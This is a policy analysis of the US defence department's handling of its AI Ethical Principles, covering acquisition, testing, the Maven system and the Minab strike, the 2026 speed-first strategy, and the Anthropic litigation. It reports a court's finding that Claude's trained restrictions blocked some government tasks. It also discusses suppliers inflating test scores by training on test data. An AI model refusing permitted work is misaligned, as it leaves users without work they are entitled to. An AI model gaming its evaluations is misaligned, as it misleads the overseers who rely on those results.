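In the Army, officers who represent the future users write a document describing what soldiers need, and headquarters approves it. The program office turns it into technical specifications, and a contracting officer turns those into terms for the supplier. Each of them can usually leave out a principle without breaking a rule. The next person may not notice, because people tend to check a document against the previous one rather than against the 2020 memorandum on the principles.

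Hicks's 2021 tenet on requirements relied partly on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the only committee it named, to catch such omissions. In August 2025 the department told the council to stop approving the services' own requirements and began to close the formal process built around it. This removed a slow step, but it also ended the council's check on those requirements.

A program manager has little reason to add anything the written requirement leaves out, because superiors judge a system's performance against that requirement. If the Army's hypothetical image tool isn't required to warn users about unfamiliar pictures, building the warning would add cost and delay and earn the manager no credit. Superiors see a missed delivery date within weeks, but poor results in snow may take years to show up, and by then the manager has often moved to another post.

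GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes proposals to supply AI targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The Army refused, because licence fees alone would have come to more than $500 million a year. An office facing costs like these will look for functions to cut, starting with those that nobody required.

Sometimes a project has hardly any requirements. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, told GAO that the department first funded the project without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliveries. Vague requirements therefore cause ordinary commercial problems too, which gives program managers a selfish reason to write better ones. Maven began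 three years before the principles, so this wasn't a failure to apply them.

### Why "traceable" and "equitable" are hard to test

The wording of the principles adds to the problem. In *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the five principles are not enough to guide development, buying and operations. Engineers, program managers and operators need terms defined for their own tasks, and without them they may misunderstand one another.

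CSET proposes borrowing from a list of terms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology was then drafting with industry and others. The department would adapt "reliable" to the institute's "reliability", "governable" to "safe" and "equitable" to "managing bias". It would also adopt six new terms, including accuracy, robustness and explainability. Only "responsible" and "traceable" would keep the department's own definitions, because CSET considers those terms unique to the department's mission.

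A shared definition would help suppliers, who could use the same vocabulary for military and civilian customers. But someone would still have to turn it into a test. An engineer told to "manage bias" knows what kind of problem to look for, but not which errors to count or how many are too many.

"Traceable" is difficult to turn into a requirement because it covers both documentation, which an auditor can check fairly easily, and whether the people concerned have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. An analyst might need to know when the image tool tends to fail, while an engineer needs to know how it was trained. The Army could set an exam for each of them, but someone would have to decide what it should cover.

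"Equitable" has a deeper problem, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. For example, software might recommend officers for promotion from two groups of 100, with 50 qualified officers in the first group and 20 in the second. If it recommends 80 percent of the qualified officers and 10 percent of the unqualified ones in each group, its error rates are the same for both groups.

In the first group it recommends 40 qualified officers and 5 unqualified ones, so 89 percent of its recommendations are right. In the second it recommends 16 qualified officers and 8 unqualified ones, so only 67 percent are right. A promotion board would have good reason to trust the recommendations less for the second group. The engineers could make these percentages equal, but then the error rates would differ between the groups. Engineering cannot settle which measure the department should prefer,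 and neither measure appears in the principle.

For the Army's image tool, the two principles could become requirements like these:

| Principle | Vague requirement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The tool shall be transparent and auditable | For every box an analyst forwards, the tool stores the picture, the model version and the analyst's decision. An auditor from outside the project can retrieve 99 of 100 randomly chosen records within ten minutes |
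| Equitable | The tool shall minimise unintended bias | The tool marks no more than 2 percent of civilian vehicles as armoured in desert, forest, snow or towns, and the rates in any two settings differ by no more than one percentage point |

A supplier could claim to meet either of the vague versions, and a tester would struggle to disagree. The testable versions cost money to check, though. If the true error rate were 2 percent everywhere and testers used 500 civilian vehicles per setting, the results for two settings could easily differ by 1.7 points by chance. Testers would need about 1,500 vehicles per setting to reduce that difference to one point, and the program office would have to pay someone to collect and label those 6,000 examples.

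The same vagueness appears outside ethics. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 AI strategy emphasised "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI. A program office would have as much trouble writing a test for that as for "equitable".

### What goes into the contract

In June 2023, GAO reported that the department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, and neither a concrete plan nor a timeline for writing any. The services had no guidance of their own, although military officials said such guidance would help them. DefenseScoop (2023) noted that work on the department-wide guidance had paused when the department created the CDAO, until the new office had a clearer plan.

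Buying AI differs enough from other purchases to need such guidance. The department designed its traditional process for hardware, with long, sequential stages. In 2020 it added a faster route for software, which an acquisition official told GAO was preferred for AI. But AI also depends on training data, can behave unexpectedly after deployment and needs continuous monitoring. Without standard terms, each contracting officer must work out how to cover these points.

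GAO's April 2026 review examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including four purchases at the Department of Defense, and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases. Officials explained that their policies did not require it, and GAO confirmed this by reading the policies. Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI.

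Maven's lesson about requirements would have been worth passing on, and so would the experience of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which bought AI for disaster planning through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Using the existing contract limited the terms the agency could add, and it could not require the supplier to run tests after the award. A military program office in a hurry could easily do the same without knowing about these limits.

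The public record of repairs is mixed:

| Gap | Planned remedy | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| No department-wide guidance on buying AI | An instruction, promised by September 2024 | GAO still listed its recommendation as open in April 2026 |
| No such guidance in the Army, Navy or Air Force | Guidance from each service, after the department issues its own | Also open in April 2026 |
| No standard contract language | An acquisition toolkit, ordered in the Pathway | Under development in September 2025 |
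| No collection of lessons from AI purchases | A policy that requires officials to collect and share them | The department agreed to this in April 2026 |
| Maven contracts without AI requirements | Metrics and performance requirements in later contracts | Maven officials reported adding them |

The first two rows are linked because GAO had recommended that the services write their guidance after the department issued its own, so one late document held up three others. The Air Force expected to finish by January 2026, but that depended on the CDAO. GAO's listing can be out of date, so some of this work may be further along than the table shows.

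The acquisition toolkit, still unfinished more than three years after the Pathway, is probably the most important missing item. It is separate from the CDAO's toolkits for project teams. The Pathway called for it to include standard solicitation language, criteria for evaluating AI, and contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights. A contracting officer could have copied a clause from it without knowing anything about AI ethics.

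Maven shows that a program can fix its own contracts. Besides adding metrics, its officials wrote more specific terms on data rights and used small contracts to try several suppliers' products before making larger purchases. But Maven was a flagship project with its own computer scientists and test officials. Smaller offices would benefit from copying these changes, and the department had no system for spreading them.

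### Suppliers' closed models

Even when a contract is well written, the department has to deal with what suppliers refuse to reveal. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force complained to GAO about opaque proprietary models. Suppliers' secrecy is understandable, since training data and methods are often what they have to sell.

Supplier secrecy affects the principles in different ways. The Army can check much of what "reliable" requires without seeing inside a model, by giving it pictures and counting its mistakes. "Traceable" is harder to check because it calls for auditable methods and data sources. Secrecy can also hide whether the supplier trained the model on the test pictures, which would inflate its reliability score. The White House budget office's 2025 guidance recommends evaluating AI on data the supplier cannot access, which avoids this problem without requiring the supplier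 to disclose anything.

The buyer also has to know which rights to ask for. Maven officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting officers on intellectual property and data, and afterwards still wanted more training on the contract clauses. If a flagship program needs that much effort to work out what to ask for, an ordinary program office may well accept the supplier's standard terms.

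The type of agreement also matters. In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, under a legal authority that exempts such agreements from most federal contracting rules. These agreements attract companies that don't normally work with the government, but they don't always include the usual protections, so officials must decide which to add. GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. The department has since used its bargaining power mainly to demand "any lawful use" of the models, a term that doesn't entitle it to information about them.

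### Testing software that keeps changing

The department tests in two main ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, often with the supplier's help and under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the system in realistic conditions, and testers independent of the program judge whether it helps the soldiers do their job. The image tool could pass developmental testing by finding 95 percent of armoured vehicles in a set of stored pictures, yet fail operational testing because tired analysts ignored its warnings or a slow radio link delayed the boxes by ten minutes.

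Both kinds of testing rely on the system staying roughly the same afterwards. Officials from Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI, told GAO that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI. If the supplier updates the image tool every month and an operational test takes three months to plan and run, then by the time the testers report, soldiers will be using a version that nobody tested in the field.

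A small update can also make a tool worse in some conditions even as its overall accuracy improves. Suppose a tenth of the test pictures show snow. An update could raise the tool's overall accuracy from 90 to 92 percent while its accuracy in snow fell from 85 to 70 percent. A program office that looked only at overall accuracy would approve the update, and a unit in the Arctic would get a worse tool.

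The usual remedy is to run every update through a fixed set of automated tests and save the expensive field trials for major changes. This works fairly well for known problems, as long as testers break down the results by setting. But a supplier that sees the results every month will gradually adjust its model to the test pictures, so testers have to keep adding new ones. Somebody also has to decide which changes count as major. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that there are no well-defined universal tests for AI, so each program has to make many of these choices itself.

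There is pressure to skip some of this, because modern software teams like to release a basic version early and improve it with feedback from users. With a targeting tool, a soldier may discover an error by hitting the wrong target. GAO reported in 2023 that officials from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Defense Digital Service had warned against rushing the first version when AI supports combat.

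### The cut to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody outside the weapons programs would check whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The military services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans of the programs it oversees and judges the results. The largest programs normally cannot enter full production until the director has reported to Congress.

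In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He cited a review that had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Less than six months earlier, the office had published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

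The law still required the office to review test plans and write reports to Congress, now with half as many people. The office is most likely to cut back on the work that supports those duties, such as developing new test methods, sending experts to watch tests and questioning plans while they can still be changed. AI needs more of this work than most technologies because its test methods are less settled.

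However, the cut probably made little direct difference to many AI projects. The office concentrates on large programs and might never have looked at something like the Army's image tool. In GAO's survey of ten uses of AI, three respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The survey began only two weeks after the memorandum, so gaps like those must have had earlier causes. The cut weakened an independent check on part of the department's AI, but there is no public example of a faulty AI system reaching soldiers because of it.

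### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven has grown well beyond the 2017 project that found objects in drone video. The geospatial agency's software still analyses imagery and picks out possible targets for people to assess. Commanders also use the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, to combine intelligence and plan strikes. The CDAO's successor, the Super Intelligence Office, supports that system, according to Soldier Systems (2026). Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

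On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, an attack hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children.

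The United States has not officially accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump said in June that nothing had led him to believe the missile was American. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a separate intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on 23 October, so almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

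*Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum repost of an article from the Russian state outlet RT, relies mostly on a June Bloomberg report. That report traces the error behind the bombing to 2019, when an American analyst noticed that a site listed as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard was a primary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official database used to prepare strikes, and the correction never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases reportedly had the same gap.

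Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September. According to Erfan's (2026) account of it, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the unpublished review cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline overstates its text, which describes AI as one of several contributing factors. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

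That last claim could mean that Maven's software examined an image and misidentified a school as a military building. It could also mean that the software moved a site already on the official list up the queue, passing on a human error from years earlier. The second reading fits the June report better, but no public evidence confirms either.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Both this and the Bloomberg reports can be true if the software worked as designed but used a wrong record. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

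The system reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Anthropic could not see how its customer had used its model, much as the Air Force had complained that it couldn't see inside its suppliers' models.

### Would better implementation have mattered?

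If the June report is right, a more accurate image model might not have saved the school, because the system already had a record that described the site as military. The gap between the databases also predates the AI Ethical Principles, and the department would have had good reason to fix it even if it had never bought any AI.

But some requirements derived from the principles could have helped. "Traceable" calls for auditable data sources. For a targeting system, that could mean showing when somebody last confirmed what each recommended target is, and warning the operator if that was several years ago. "Reliable" calls for testing within defined uses, so testers could have planted outdated records in an exercise and counted how many went undetected. Either would have given people a chance to ask for a newer image. It isn't publicly known whether Maven had such a warning, or whether anyone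 saw one and ignored it.

A warning also helps only if someone has time to act on it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Planners prepare many targets long in advance and many teams work at once, so the average doesn't show how long each target got. But at that pace, an operator who sees dozens of warnings an hour will start to dismiss them. Directive 3000.09 would have added little, because it does not require senior review for a system that recommends targets for people to approve.

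The department's civilian harm staff might have made a more direct difference. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian deaths. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and gave the commands that plan operations specialists whose work included helping planners understand who lives, works or studies near a target. In early 2025 the department moved to close the centre and the Pentagon office responsible for civilian harm policy, even though Congress had written the centre into law. Erfan relays that the civilian protection office had been gutted by the time of the strike, and that investigators counted the cuts among the causes.

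An analyst recognised the school in 2019, so a specialist who looked at the site again probably could have too. But nobody has shown that a full team would have reviewed this target before the first day of a war. The staff cuts help explain the strike, but it might have happened without them.

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI can be a reasonable response to overreliance on AI, because software is good at comparing thousands of records and finding two that disagree. It could have caught the 2019 correction if someone had first connected the databases.

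## What happened when the department's leaders changed their aims?

In 2026 the department's leaders made speed the main aim of its work on AI. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set that aim in a January strategy, and President Trump followed in June with an order that also covered the intelligence agencies. Neither repealed the five AI Ethical Principles. But Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI", and the department shut out the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its model.

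These decisions were reversals rather than stalls. Officials who now neglect the older work are doing what their superiors asked, so any additional staff would probably end up working on the new aim. Stalls and reversals can also overlap. The Responsible AI Working Council stopped meeting more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy can't have caused that lapse, but it gave officials less reason to correct it.

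### The January strategy

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) is a six-page memorandum signed by Hegseth and issued on 9 January. It orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and begins with seven "pace-setting projects". One is GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the department's three million staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Each project had six months to demonstrate something to its users.

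Hegseth backed the strategy with deadlines and powers that the Pathway never had:

- The CDAO must arrange for the newest AI models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models.
- The CDAO must measure how quickly the seven projects deploy AI and report to the Deputy Secretary every month.
- Each military department, combatant command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven.
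- A component that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify itself to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering within seven days.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law.

After four years, the CDAO had no metrics under the Pathway for whether Responsible AI was working, and it could only advise the components on most questions. By contrast, it got metrics for speed immediately, and on data it could make a reluctant component explain itself within a week. The department evidently knew how to give a central office influence when its leaders cared enough about the result.

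The 30-day target leaves little time for testing. Automated tests could fit within 30 days and may be enough for a tool that summarises documents, but they are a poor substitute for field trials of a tool that marks targets.

Hegseth accepted this tradeoff openly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He also said the department must remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

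### A new meaning for Responsible AI

The strategy mentions Responsible AI only once, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". There, Hegseth says the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and that its models must be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications.

The CDAO had 90 days to enforce the first condition by setting benchmarks for "model objectivity". The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July, to enforce the second by putting standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this term can't forbid a particular use, such as surveillance, if the law allows it.

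The older meaning concerned the department's own conduct, including how it tests AI and who is accountable for it, while the new one is mostly about what suppliers may build in or forbid. A model could therefore meet both of Hegseth's conditions without anyone having tested it for its intended use or being able to switch it off. The strategy does not call such a model acceptable, and it never mentions the five principles. But it directs the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with it, so the strategy should take precedence where it conflicts with the Pathway.

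"Any lawful use" also fits awkwardly with the "reliable" principle, which requires explicit, well-defined uses and testing for each one. The two are compatible if the department signs a broad contract and then defines and tests each use itself. That work falls to program offices, which often have no written requirement to do it.

### The President's June memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June. *Speed Over Caution* from the Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four pillars:

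- *Adoption*: find missions where AI can help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
- *Adaptation*: use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build or customise it where commercial products don't fit.
- *Assurance*: make sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company can disable it or prevent its use.
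- *Accountability*: keep AI within the Constitution and the law, with commanders and agency heads answerable for this.

The memorandum keeps more of the older approach than its reputation suggests. "Reliable" and "responsible" have clear counterparts in it, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and correct it, which is close to "governable". "Traceable" has no close counterpart. The nearest to "equitable" is a ban on using AI to embed "ideological bias", which is a different problem from software that makes more errors about one group than another. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days and a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days.

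The accountability pillar also forbids using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance or censor free speech. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, calls the language on civil liberties "lip service". That worry is fair because the text mostly repeats existing legal duties, though the orders on testing add something new if officials carry them out.

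The clearest repeal of the year was Trump's one-sentence repeal of President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. Biden had issued the memorandum in October 2024 (Fudan University, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration*, 2026). Its accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessments and human oversight for others.

The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts only with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars, and only as far as the law allows. The order also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

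The order doesn't mention usage limits by name. It could still cover a company that restricts government use, because the assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure that no company has the capability to "prevent use of" a system that troops depend on. Whether a contract clause counts as such a capability is unclear. A hidden off-switch plainly does, but a clause that the company can enforce only by suing afterwards arguably doesn't. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements, which may settle the question.

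### The dispute with Anthropic

Trump signed the June memorandum while the government was in court over this kind of limit. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest chronology. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and signed one of its July 2025 agreements with the company.

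In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, the company believed AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

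Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

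The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, while Maven reportedly still used Claude. On 3 March Hegseth made formal designations under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

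#### The government's case

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

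The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, made the argument more generally. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* maintains that officials accountable to the President and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It also argues that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or set conditions on its use, creates a risk to operations even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

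#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared, because once the department has installed a Claude model, the company cannot view the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case. The two limits existed only in the contract. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael cited.

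Anthropic could also point to the government's own behaviour, which is hard to explain if the government really expected sabotage. On 4 March, the day the company received the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the company discussed its new Mythos model with senior White House officials.

#### Two courts, two answers

The courts were applying laws with different wording, which explains part of their disagreement:

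| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for the department's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
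| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

On 26 March, Anthropic won an early court order pausing the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In April, the appeals court refused a similar request. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

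In the August ruling, Lin found that the designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She accepted that the department is free to choose its suppliers, but objected to the much broader penalties.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one of these incidents, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

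The judges also disagreed about whether motive mattered. The majority considered what Anthropic does rather than why, and read "manipulate" to include skilful control even without bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she believed Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that under the majority's reading, a supplier could become a security risk just by enforcing an open contract term. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson made much the same point.

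On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The government was likely to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until a court changes the September decision.

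The department has a good argument for buying from someone else, because a military that depends on a model needs to know what the model will do. Judge Gregory Katsas noted at the May hearing, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), that the department will need new models every few months, so proof that the present one is safe from interference solves only part of the problem. This is a reason to test each new model and, if necessary, change suppliers. It is a weaker reason to treat a company that states its limits openly like a saboteur, particularly after the department threatened to force that company to keep supplying the product.

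Anthropic's two limits also gave less protection than one might assume from the dispute over them, because the company could not see how the department used Claude and so had no direct way to detect a breach. If the department drops the limit on autonomous warfare, the main remaining check is senior review under Directive 3000.09. The directive has no equivalent review for mass surveillance, which other laws and policies limit.

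### Does Responsible AI slow adoption down?

The Pathway predicted that Responsible AI would speed up adoption, because people would be readier to use AI they trusted. Hegseth and Michael see delay as the bigger danger. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that he also believes the department has historically used too little AI.

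Neither side has measured whether its claim is true. Testing the Pathway's claim would require comparing similar projects with and without a Responsible AI assessment, and recording how soon soldiers used each tool and how often it failed. Testing Hegseth's would require comparing the harm from late AI with the harm from faulty AI, and his strategy doesn't estimate either.

The best evidence for the trust argument is the Defense Innovation Unit's pilot, but it is weak because the Unit could not separate the effect of Responsible AI from that of good engineering. The pilot does show that the paperwork is quick, since one set of worksheets would take a company at most about 18 hours. Waiting for realistic tests takes much longer, so the serious dispute is about testing.

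The Iran war counts against a simple version of the trust argument. Commanders used Maven on a huge scale although much of the Pathway was unfinished, and Central Command expanded its use of AI even after the Minab strike. Mistrust was clearly not holding that command back. It may still hold back less eager users, such as a personnel office worried about biased promotions.

Hegseth's side can cite Horowitz's account of officials who avoided autonomous weapons because they feared the review process, though Horowitz named no project that was lost this way. Maven's early contracts are evidence against Hegseth's side. Haste left them vague and made it harder to hold suppliers to what they had agreed to deliver.

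The Anthropic dispute also shows that Hegseth's two aims, getting the best models within 30 days and using them without limits, can conflict. When Anthropic, a leading supplier, would not agree to unrestricted use, the department gave up access to a model he had just praised. He may have judged that accepting the limits would cause worse delays later, but in the short run his demand left the department with fewer models to choose from.

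It would make more sense to set the pace by how much harm a mistake could do. If an AI tool drafts a poor summary of a meeting, someone can correct it the next day, so a month of extra testing probably wouldn't be worth the delay. An error in a targeting tool can kill people before anyone notices it. The strategy sets the same 30-day target for both. Its new speed metrics could eventually help settle the argument, but only if the department also publishes error rates.

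### Which commitments survived

By early December 2026, the older commitments had fared very differently:

| Commitment | Type of document | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles | Secretary's memorandum | Neither new memorandum repealed or mentioned them |
| Meaning of Responsible AI | Used in several documents | Hegseth redefined it |
| The Pathway | Strategy | Not repealed, but the CDAO must align it with the January strategy |
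| The CDAO's main toolkit | Toolkit | Renamed, with a phrase about ethics gone from its summary |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive | Still in force while the department prepares an update |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | President's memorandum | Repealed and replaced |
| Notice to Congress when the department waives senior review | Law | Still in force |

Trump repealed the presidential memorandum, but the toolkit stayed online with a new name. Binding force alone can't explain this, because the memorandum was the most binding of the documents outside the law and the toolkit was the least. A better explanation is that leaders remove the rules that get in their way. The toolkit and the Pathway could not stop a program office from doing anything, so leaders had little reason to abolish them. The same is true of the principles outside weapon systems.

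A policy's binding force does help explain how leaders change it. Hegseth could redefine Responsible AI with a signature because the term rested on memorandums and strategies. Directive 3000.09 was harder to change because a new version has to go through a formal process. Until the department issues a new version, the directive still binds weapons projects to the five principles.

The Barrier Removal Board could weaken this protection. Its power covers "non-statutory requirements", and the January strategy lists no exceptions. Read literally, that power could extend to parts of the directive, although the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive senior review. There is no public evidence that the board has tried to use its power this way.

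### Putting the rules into law

The board can't change a rule that is set in law, and a new Secretary can't cancel it with a memorandum. Members of Congress have proposed provisions in the Senate's defence authorisation bill, and Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have a separate bill. Existing law mostly requires the department to report to Congress, by giving notice of waivers and reporting yearly on lethal autonomous weapons. It does not require the department to follow the five principles.

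A law can preserve an office's duties without providing enough people to carry them out. The department moved to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and cut about half the staff of the operational test office, although Congress had written both into law.

A rule's wording would matter as much as its legal status. The Anthropic cases depended heavily on whether a law mentioned "an adversary" or "any person", and the appeals court deferred considerably to the department on national security. If Congress copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, the department could no longer delete it, but officials would still decide what "appropriate" means, and judges might well accept their answer. A law requiring a named official to approve each autonomous weapon, and to report the number of approvals and refusals annually, would leave much less to interpret.

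## Which explanation of the stall fits the evidence best?

Since the early 1970s, researchers have studied why government plans so often achieve little even with money and goodwill behind them. Four explanations from their work could apply to the AI Ethical Principles: too many approvals, a policy that exists partly for show, vague aims, and weak incentives for the people who do the work. A fifth explanation is that nobody knows how to test for some of what the principles demand. Weak incentives fit the Pentagon's record best. Vague aims and missing tests made the stall worse, while long chains of approval explain delay better than failure. It is much harder to judge how far the policy was for show.

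### Too many approvals

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973) is about a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration planned to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal so that a private company would expand there and hire minority workers. The money was available, local people seemed willing and there was little conflict, but according to *The EDA in Oakland*, almost nothing had happened after several years. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to reach a great many agreements and then keep them.

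Pressman and Wildavsky used simple arithmetic to show that a plan can be likely to fail even when each approval it needs is likely to be granted. If a plan needs twenty independent approvals and each has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of getting all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. They counted 70 agreements in the Oakland case. At 95 percent each, the chance of getting all 70 would be under 3 percent.

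The obvious objection is that approvals are rarely independent, and that people who hear "no" usually ask again. The result changes a lot under other assumptions:

| Assumption about the twenty approvals | Chance of getting all of them |
|---|---|
| Independent, with one try each at 95 percent | 36 percent |
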